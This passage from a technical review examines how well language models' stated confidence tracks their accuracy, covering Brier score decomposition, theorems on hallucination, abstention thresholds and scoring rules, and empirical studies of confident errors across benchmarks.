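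In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model was right on 45 of the 60 answers it gave with 90% confidence and 24 of the 40 it gave with 60% confidence. Its Brier score of 0.222 is its reliability (0.0135) minus its resolution (0.0054) plus its uncertainty (0.2139). Correcting the stated confidence would remove only the 0.0135, because resolution depends on which answers the model groups together.

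The same calculation shows what RLCR, the reinforcement learning method with a Brier penalty, achieved on HotpotQA. The accuracies and Brier scores below come from Damani and colleagues. The three components are calculated from their rounded figures, so they are approximate.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| Reliability | 0.137 | 0.001 |
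| Resolution | 0 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |

If the RLCR model had stated 62.1% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.235. Varying its confidence between answers lowered that score by only about a tenth (between 9% and 13%, allowing for rounding). About 85% of the total improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from better calibration, and the rest came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

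A resolution of 0.026 is what a model would have if half its answers were right 78% of the time, the other half were right 46% of the time, and its confidence identified the two halves. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.67, close to the 0.69 that Damani and colleagues measured. A reader would learn something from its confidence, but more than a fifth of the answers in the better half would be wrong. (The reliability in the table assumes that the expected calibration error of 0.03 is spread evenly over the answers. If it isn't, reliability and resolution are both somewhat larger.)

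The reward alone may not explain this, because the separate classifier did no better, with a Brier score of 0.22. A model of that size may not have had the information needed to do much better.

Another of Damani and colleagues' baselines had the opposite strengths. It used the average probability of the ordinarily trained model's answer tokens as its confidence. This ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was a far worse estimate of how often the answers were right, with an ECE of 0.36.

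### A theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate

So far, the argument shows only that a calibrated model can still give wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated language model must produce false statements at a certain rate, but they use "calibrated" in a different sense, and the model in their theorem never states any confidence.

The theorem treats a language model as a source of text that runs without a prompt. Its calibration depends on how often it generates each piece of information, compared with how often that piece occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for every probability z, the pieces it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in that kind of text. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, pushes models in this direction because it rewards accurate text prediction.

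Kalai and Vempala consider only arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. They call such a piece of information a *factoid*, whether it is true or false, and they make several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in them is true.
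- Plausible false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. There are many more lunches that Alexa Wilkins didn't have than lunches she had.
- Once the training documents are known, every factoid absent from them is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala call this *regularity*.

The first assumption is deliberately generous to the model, since real training text contains errors.

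The proof then needs an estimate of how much the training data left out. If we remove one document at random from the training set, its fact will be missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared exactly once. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document contains a fact the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

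If that chance is 20%, a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its output to factoids it has not seen, because ordinary text does. But the model can't tell which unseen factoids are true, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly all of that 20% will be false. With at least 99% probability over the draw of the training data, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

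where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The miscalibration term matters more, because it allows a model to hallucinate less by being less calibrated in this sense.

The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes the training facts, repeats them most of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random. If it picks unseen factoids as often as the Good–Turing estimate suggests, it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen exactly once.

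The theorem covers fewer kinds of hallucination than the paper's title suggests. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, it predicts that a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. But books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, a common and troublesome kind of hallucination. It also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause invented references.

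The strength of the bound also depends heavily on the regularity assumption. If unseen factoids are equally likely to be true but may differ in expected frequency, the error term grows with the number of training documents. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that this weaker bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

A model can still state calibrated confidence while hallucinating less. If asked what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, it can decline to answer, or it can guess and state 2% confidence. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose answer probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that later training reduces hallucination but worsens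 calibration, though they acknowledge that calibration on an exam is not the kind their theorem describes.

For stated confidence, the theorem is useful mainly because it explains where one type of error comes from. In principle, a calibrated model should state very low confidence in these errors, which could flag them. For example, a guess at a birthday absent from the training data has about one chance in 365 of being right, so the model would state roughly 0.3%.

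### Saying "I don't know" below a threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can abstain. The argument starts from the premise that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one. Recognition is measured with a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model classifies a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid answers to errors. For facts that the training data leave undetermined, the test error rate can approach one half, so the rate of false statements can approach one.

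The earlier result therefore holds for questions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One correction term in the bound is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

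Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for these *base models*, which have had no further training. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but that would not matter to users.

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished assistants still guess because developers mark each answer simply as right or wrong, which favours guessing just as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning does. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine were graded this way and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

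They propose that each question come with a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.)

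Under this rule, a model has to give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, which might be "sometime in autumn" instead of a date. It doesn't have to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration* and propose checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. They leave open whether existing models have it.

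Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, 400 of them at 95% confidence and 200 each at 80%, 60% and 30%. It gets 720 right and 280 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 800 | 140 | 17.5% | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | 600 | 60 | 10% | 180 |
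| 90% | 9 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 340 |

With the 90% threshold, the model avoids 260 of its 280 errors but also withholds nearly half of its right answers. It stated the remaining 20 errors with 95% confidence, so avoiding them would require a threshold above 95%, at which this model would answer nothing. In general, a calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is above t can still have an error rate of up to 1 − t among the answers it gives.

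Abstention also depends on discrimination. A second model with the same accuracy could state 72% confidence for every answer and be just as well calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its right answers. It would answer every question at a threshold of 50%, making all 280 errors, and none at 75%.

If the model is overconfident, the threshold fails in the other direction. Suppose only 75% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. At the 90% threshold, the model would still give them, and its average score on each would be 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points. So the reply from Kalai and colleagues makes calibration at high confidence more important and is a good argument for calibration training, but it offers little protection against errors that remain above the threshold.

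The abstention reward that Damani and colleagues tried (1, 0.5 and 0) is equivalent to this rule at a threshold of 50%, since subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result gives 1, 0 and −1. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to use explicit thresholds that can vary, so a model would have to judge its chance of being right more finely than a single 50% threshold requires.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

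Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn the same penalty into a score for stated confidence. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines a user who accepts an answer whenever its stated confidence s is at least t, and averages the user's points over every threshold from 0 to 1. An answer counts at all thresholds up to s and earns nothing above it. Adding up the points gives

- s for a right answer, and
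- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A right answer at 95% confidence earns 0.95. A wrong answer loses 0.19 at 50% confidence, 2.05 at 95% and 3.62 at 99%. Because the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where a wrong answer loses 8.2.

If a model states confidence s in an answer with probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s equals p, so the model does best by stating p. Its expected score is then never below zero. It is about 0.80 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and only 0.005 for one with a 10% chance. A negative average is therefore a sign of overconfidence, however hard the questions are.

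Wu and colleagues tested 12 models without adding any calibration training. Each model wrote an answer and a confidence value. The tests included MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | MedQA: right | ECE | BAS | SimpleQA: right | ECE | BAS |
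|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.026 | 0.76 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.035 | 0.70 | 21.4% | 0.705 | −1.30 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91.0% | 0.026 | 0.74 | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.0% | 0.036 | 0.57 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.39 | 8.5% | 0.841 | −3.63 |

All 12 models had a positive score on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. On average over the thresholds, a user who relied on a model's stated confidence on SimpleQA would have done better by ignoring every answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the sign of the score varied by model. GPT-oss-120b solved 75.0% and scored 0.57, while GPT-4o solved 11.7% and scored −5.06.

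The MedQA scores are weaker evidence of the models' self-knowledge than they seem. GPT-4o would have received its actual score, about 0.70, if it had stated 91.3% confidence in every answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.76, only slightly above the 0.72 it would have received by stating a single confidence for every answer. Most of each score comes from high accuracy combined with suitably high confidence, and very little comes from knowing which answers are wrong.

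The score also depends on how Wu and colleagues weight the confidence thresholds. Their standard version gives equal weight to a user who would accept an answer at 10% confidence and one who requires 90%, but a doctor would rarely accept an answer at 10%. When they weighted each threshold in proportion to its square, giving high thresholds more weight, GPT-4o's MedQA score fell from 0.70 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.76 to 0.60.

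BAS can reveal confident errors that expected calibration error (ECE) misses. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97 versus −1.26) because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Wu and colleagues asked models for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and used the most probable one, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The four other models they tested this way also improved but remained below zero.

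Wu and colleagues then corrected the stated confidence without training the models. They used 1,000 questions to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, and applied it to 1,000 others. The curve can lower the numbers but cannot reverse their order. The last two columns below, calculated from the accuracies in the main test, show the score for stating average accuracy every time and the score for perfect discrimination, which means stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

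| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | Constant confidence | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.194 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.196 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.085 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.089 |

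The correction removed nearly all the calibration error, and a user would no longer lose by trusting the numbers. But the resulting score was near zero, which a model would also get by always abstaining. The corrected confidence was about as useful as giving every answer the same number, and far less useful than confidence that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The third premise of the argument therefore holds in practice in this case. Calibration training can in principle do better than a fixed curve because it can change which answers get high confidence, but ECE alone would not show whether it had.

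### When the model's picture of the world is wrong

Kalai and colleagues treat the hallucinations of finished assistants largely as guesses that the model should have withheld. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) object that this view leaves out the more basic problem. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows in the output. To apply the definition, a researcher must specify what counts as true (a source document, a database, the state of a web page), what part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

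One objection to the calibration view uses the example of an *agent*, a model that acts on a web page for a user. Suppose the page has a "Submit" button, but the agent's internal picture of the page leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent may recognize and report that it is unsure how to finish the task. This avoids a hallucination, but the agent's picture of the page is still wrong and the form remains unsent.

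This point about usefulness is sound, but it doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who claim only that abstention can prevent false statements. Liu and colleagues accept that a model with an imperfect picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. They add that a model can have an excellent picture and still hallucinate, by making overconfident statements about things it can only partly observe.

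Their own boundaries are also hard to apply. By the formal definition, any false claim is a hallucination, including an invented birthday. But elsewhere they use a separate category, "incentive or reward errors", for cases where a model represents its uncertainty internally but answers confidently because of its training. The bluffs that Kalai and colleagues describe seem to belong there. To decide whether a false birthday is a hallucination, we would then need to know what the model represents internally, which we can't determine from the output alone.

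Liu and colleagues treat "X is 70% likely to be true" as a claim about a probability, separate from the claim that X is true. A wrong name given at 25% confidence may therefore not count as a plain false claim. They let each test's designers decide how to extract and judge such claims, so two tests could give different hallucination rates for the same calibrated model.

The world-model view is most helpful for explaining errors that remain above a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions. If a model has absorbed a false claim and assigns it a 95% probability of being true, it will still state the claim under a rule to answer only above 90%. The model is not bluffing, and its confidence may even be calibrated, if 19 out of 20 answers at that level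 are right.

Correcting such an error requires better information or better reasoning. In one test, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Abstaining would have avoided the wrong answer but still left the user without the correct count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

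## How many confident errors remain

Calibration training doesn't produce perfect calibration in practice, so we can't determine from theory alone how many confident errors remain. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted these errors in the same model before and after training.

### One model before and after training

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, to train Llama-3.1-8B to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. They tested the model on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts, while most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA require only one.

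On 2WikiMultihopQA, the reported share of wrong answers with stated confidence above 50% fell from 84.8% to 13.3%, and mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.823 to 0.343. The other datasets show the same trend, but the paper contains two conflicting counts of wrong answers above 50% confidence, one in a summary by dataset and one in a breakdown of the errors.

| Questions | Mean confidence when wrong: before | After | Above 50%, summary: before | After | Above 50%, breakdown: before | After |
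|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.823 | 0.343 | 84.8% | 13.3% | 88.4% | 38.6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.854 | 0.293 | 92.2% | 4.0% | 95.3% | 29.2% |
| MuSiQue | 0.809 | 0.207 | 84.6% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 19.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.888 | 0.426 | 96.3% | 0.4% | 98.1% | 60.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.329 | 94.4% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 37.3% |

The summary probably counts wrong answers given with confidence above 70%, although its label says 50%. Its percentages work out to about 63 wrong answers after training, and a separate count by confidence level lists exactly 63 above 70%, with another 500 between 50% and 70%. (Those 500 could all have been stated at exactly 50%, but that fits the mean confidences less well.) In a third comparison in the paper, also on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence falls from 88.5% to 3.2%. The drop is large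 on any count, but confident errors could still make up anywhere from 3% to 39% of the wrong answers on this one dataset.

After training, the model stated more than 70% confidence in 63 of its 1,611 wrong answers, down from 1,482 of 1,672 before training. The number of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 30% or below rose from 124 to 1,047. The model was wrong almost as often as before, but it now usually stated lower confidence in its wrong answers.

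The 500 errors made at 50% to 70% confidence are less harmful than errors at 90%, but a reader who accepts any answer rated more likely right than wrong would accept them all. Guo and colleagues also sampled repeated answers to 500 questions. Where the model stated between 50% and 70% confidence, 38% of the sampled answers were right. High confidence had become rare, but on the 57 questions where the model stated 90% or more, 22% of the sampled answers were wrong, about twice the error rate expected at 90% confidence.

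Some of the improvement came from lower confidence in all answers, including right ones. On TriviaQA, the trained model was right 68% of the time, but its mean confidence was about 48% (55% in right answers and 33% in wrong ones). It had become underconfident by about 20 points, and its ECE barely improved, from 0.24 to 0.21. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was still overconfident by about 16 points. The model did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better after training, as the gap in mean confidence between them grew from about 9 points to between 16 and 36, depending on the dataset.

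A lower ECE doesn't guarantee fewer confident errors. In their comparison on 2WikiMultihopQA, Guo and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's stated confidences with one fitted formula and leaves the model itself unchanged. This cut the ECE from 0.36 to 0.19, but 69% of the wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 7% to 9% of wrong answers above 50%, but its ECE was slightly higher, at 0.20 to 0.23, and it lowered accuracy by two or three points.

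### Which errors stayed confident

If the summary does count errors above 70%, about 48 of the 63 came from 2WikiMultihopQA. One question asked whether two films, *Je Suis Né d'une Cigogne* and *La Chair de l'Orchidée*, come from the same country. Both are French. The trained model placed the second in Belgium, correctly reasoned that France and Belgium are different countries, and answered "No" with 90% confidence. Guo and colleagues consider this the typical remaining failure on multi-step questions. The model gets one fact wrong early and reasons consistently from it, so no later step gives it grounds to lower its confidence.

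When the model's reasoning did express doubt, its stated confidence tended to be lower. Asked when Spanish Town became the capital of Jamaica, the trained model wrote that it wasn't sure the town had ever been the capital. It then guessed 1704 (the answer key has 1534) and stated 5% confidence.

Guo and colleagues trained another version of the model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. On 1,100 new questions, the model marked 73% of its wrong answers, up from 39% before training. It also marked 41% of its right answers. One error it left unmarked was on a question about which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point. The model answered "golf" (the correct answer is water polo) in a single step, with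 no chain of reasoning in which a doubt could have come up.

### Confidence in answers that contradict each other

Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without an answer key. At most one of two mutually exclusive answers can be right, so a model that gives 80% confidence to each is overconfident. Damani and colleagues used this to test RLCR. They had the model answer each question several times, grouped identical answers, averaged the stated confidence within each group, and added up the averages. For mutually exclusive answers, the total should be at most 1, and exactly 1 if the answers cover every possibility.

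Suppose a model is asked five times where someone was born. It outputs "Lyon" three times, with 60%, 70% and 80% confidence, and "Marseille" twice, with 60% and 80%. Its average confidence is 70% for each town, which adds up to 140%. The person can't have been born in both towns, so the total should be at most 100%. It is therefore at least 40 percentage points too high, wherever the person was born.

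Calibration training made the model's confidence more coherent on all three datasets, but the RLCR model's totals clustered closely around 1 only on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions. On the two datasets it was not trained on, the totals exceeded 1 for both RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning, though RLCR's were much closer to 1.

A model can pass this test while being consistently and confidently wrong. If it names the same wrong town every time at 95% confidence, its total is 0.95. The total also weights an answer that appears once the same as one that appears twenty times, so it can grow with the number of attempts.

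Damani and colleagues also had the RLCR model repeatedly analyze the same answer and state its confidence each time. For most questions, its stated confidence hardly changed, and averaging the repeated ratings improved the Brier score only modestly. Asking a model to rate the same answer again is therefore unlikely to expose many confident errors.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Confident errors don't always come from missing knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly. They call these cases CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". A case has to pass three checks:

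1. The model knows the answer. It gives the right answer consistently, both in its most probable reply and in five random samples.
2. The model answers wrongly when the same question follows a different introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

Simhi and colleagues used two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and Bob answers the questions. The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They gave the models no calibration training and did not use verbalized confidence. Instead, they measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

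The threshold was the value that separated equal numbers of right answers and hallucinations with the fewest mistakes, where a mistake was a hallucination above the threshold or a right answer below it. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above this threshold. These percentages include only hallucinations on questions whose answers the models knew.

The threshold could be fairly low. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child's introduction, it was a token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of hallucinations exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of hallucinations were at 0.9 or above. Certainty in hallucinations was as high in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 as in the 9-billion version, or slightly higher.

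Some hallucinations will exceed the threshold unless the measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly, so the 10–40% could have been noise. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced CHOKE cases under both introductions. They calculated the overlap as the number of questions that were cases under both divided by the number that were cases under at least one, and compared it with the overlap in 10,000 random selections of the same number of hallucinations. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, against 4% for the random selections. The same model on Natural Questions, measured by semantic entropy, had the lowest overlap, 7% against 3%. The overlap was significantly above chance for every model, dataset and measure compared.

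This is good evidence that the errors are systematic. It is weaker evidence that they form a distinct kind of hallucination, because on some questions a model might assign high token probabilities to whatever answer it gives.

Simhi and colleagues then had the models abstain whenever their certainty was too low. They measured certainty by token probability, by the diversity of sampled answers and by predictive entropy, which is how unpredictable the model's output is on average. Each method left a substantial share of the hallucinations in all six models, and the diversity of sampled answers did worst. A stricter threshold would have removed more hallucinations, but also more right answers.

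The results bear only indirectly on calibration training. A model trained to state its confidence might give a low number for some of these answers even when the token probability is high, but Simhi and colleagues did not test this. The introductions are also a problem, particularly the one with Alice and Bob, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes Alice as the smarter of the two, and says Bob only needs to get two of four questions right. A wrong answer from Bob could therefore be a plausible continuation of the story. But the models also made confident errors after the child's introduction, which gives no such reason for a wrong answer.

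The study may also understate the problem. It leaves out every question to which the model consistently gives the same false answer, since those questions fail the first check.

### Confident errors by models that check other models

A second model might catch errors that a model's own confidence doesn't reveal. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. Six models served as judges, each deciding whether a text contained a given type, such as a false fact, a claim its source did not support, or a contradiction within the text. Five were decision models, which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model that stated its own estimates, so only its figures are verbalized confidence. The study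 used all six as their providers offered them, with no added calibration training.

Four of the five decision models made between 10% and 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The figure was 47% for the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, and 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

These percentages depend partly on how often a model reports high confidence. GPT-6 Sol reported confidence of 0.9 or more for 88% of its decisions, so about 88% of its errors would have been at that level if its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy. The actual share was 69%, which means its high-confidence decisions were wrong only about a fifth less often than its decisions overall. Cloudflare's decision model, clef, reported such confidence for 25% of its decisions, and these included 10% of its errors. Its high-confidence decisions were therefore wrong about 60% less often than its decisions overall, which makes its confidence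 much more useful as a warning of errors.

The reliability of confidence also varied by type of hallucination. The decision models' confidence was least reliable when they judged whether a response had followed its instructions. On that task they were overconfident by 14 points on average, and the AUROC of their confidence was 0.64. GPT-6 Luna did worst on claims that the source did not support, where it was right less than half the time at every level of confidence between 0.55 and 0.95.

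Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the best decision model passes its least confident decisions to another model. Passing on 20–30% of the items raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on texts with the hallucination and the accuracy on texts without it) by 2 to 3 points for false facts, fabricated facts and unsupported claims. For contradictions within a text, every share they tried made the result worse. The first model keeps the decisions it is confident about, so its confident errors never reach the second.

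### Hallucination rates of frontier models

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a "hallucination rate" for commercial models. The rate comes from a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and describes it as a measure of factual recall and "knowledge calibration". Calibration here means recognizing gaps in one's knowledge, and the scores do not use stated confidence.

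The two main scores are

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. An example with two hypothetical models, each asked 1,000 questions, shows how much this rate differs from calibration.

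| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, with perfectly calibrated confidence | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Rarely answers, and always states 99% | 5 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% | 0 |

A reader could rely on every confidence level the first model states, yet it has the worst possible hallucination rate. The second model's rate is excellent, even though half the answers it gives at 99% confidence are wrong.

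Real rankings show the same effect. In one edition, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. By the definition of the rate, MiniCPM5-1B declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly. In an edition from around the time of GPT-5.5, that model has the highest accuracy, at 57%, but xAI's Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

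The index is in effect the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold fixed at 50%. It discourages wild guesses, but a wrong answer loses one point whether the model would have stated 55% or 99% confidence. So neither score can measure how many of a frontier model's errors are confident.

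## What calibration training teaches a model to detect

Calibration training makes confident errors rarer, but some remain. Whether more of the same training could remove them depends on whether the model's confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be right or only how consistently it gives that answer. The two usually agree, because a model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer every time. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

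### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two with multiple-choice questions that models answered directly, without reasoning first. One run of the model gives the probability of each option, and the probability of the right option is the model's accuracy on that question. Output consistency is

1 − H / log M,

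where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option, right or wrong, has all the probability.

Suppose a model answering a four-option question puts 97% probability on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so its output consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. The next table compares this case with four others.

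| Right option | Three wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Confidence would be about 1% in the last row if it tracked accuracy, but the same as in the first row if it tracked output consistency. In the second case, plotting confidence against accuracy would give a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and lowest near 25% accuracy.

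### What ten models learned

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy. The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) with four options and with ten, program-generated arithmetic problems with four options and with ten, and MedMCQA (medicine) with four.

The researchers assigned whole topics to either training or testing. The medical models, for example, trained on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other topics, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is much closer to the training topics (harder multiplication, and addition and subtraction of all sizes).

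In training, the model received a question with its answer options and an instruction to estimate its chance of being right without answering. A probe converted the network's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights, called adapters, to reduce the squared difference between that number and the original model's accuracy on the question. The trained confidence is therefore the probe's output, not verbalized confidence.

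Before training, the researchers had each model write its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages were practically unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy on the test topics was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of written percentages. The researchers also gave the chat models plain text without their usual chat format, which may have made the written percentages worse.

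The average correlation hides a pattern across individual questions. Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on medicine, had about the right confidence on questions it usually got right and was slightly underconfident on questions with middling accuracy. It was far too confident on many questions with accuracy near zero, where it reliably chose the same wrong option. These differences produce the U-shape in the table. The same confidence values had a nearly linear relationship with output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

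Suppose a model can detect only its own consistency. It puts 97% on a single option in each of 100 questions, and that option is right in 80 of them. In the other 20, it puts 1% on the right option. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Because its consistency is the same on every question, predicting 0.78 each time gives the smallest squared error. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not distinguish the 20 errors from the 80 right answers.

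The same reasoning explains why the medical model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, even though its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Accuracy is exactly 25%, or chance, when output consistency is zero, and more consistent answers are right more often on average, so consistency alone never justifies a prediction below that.

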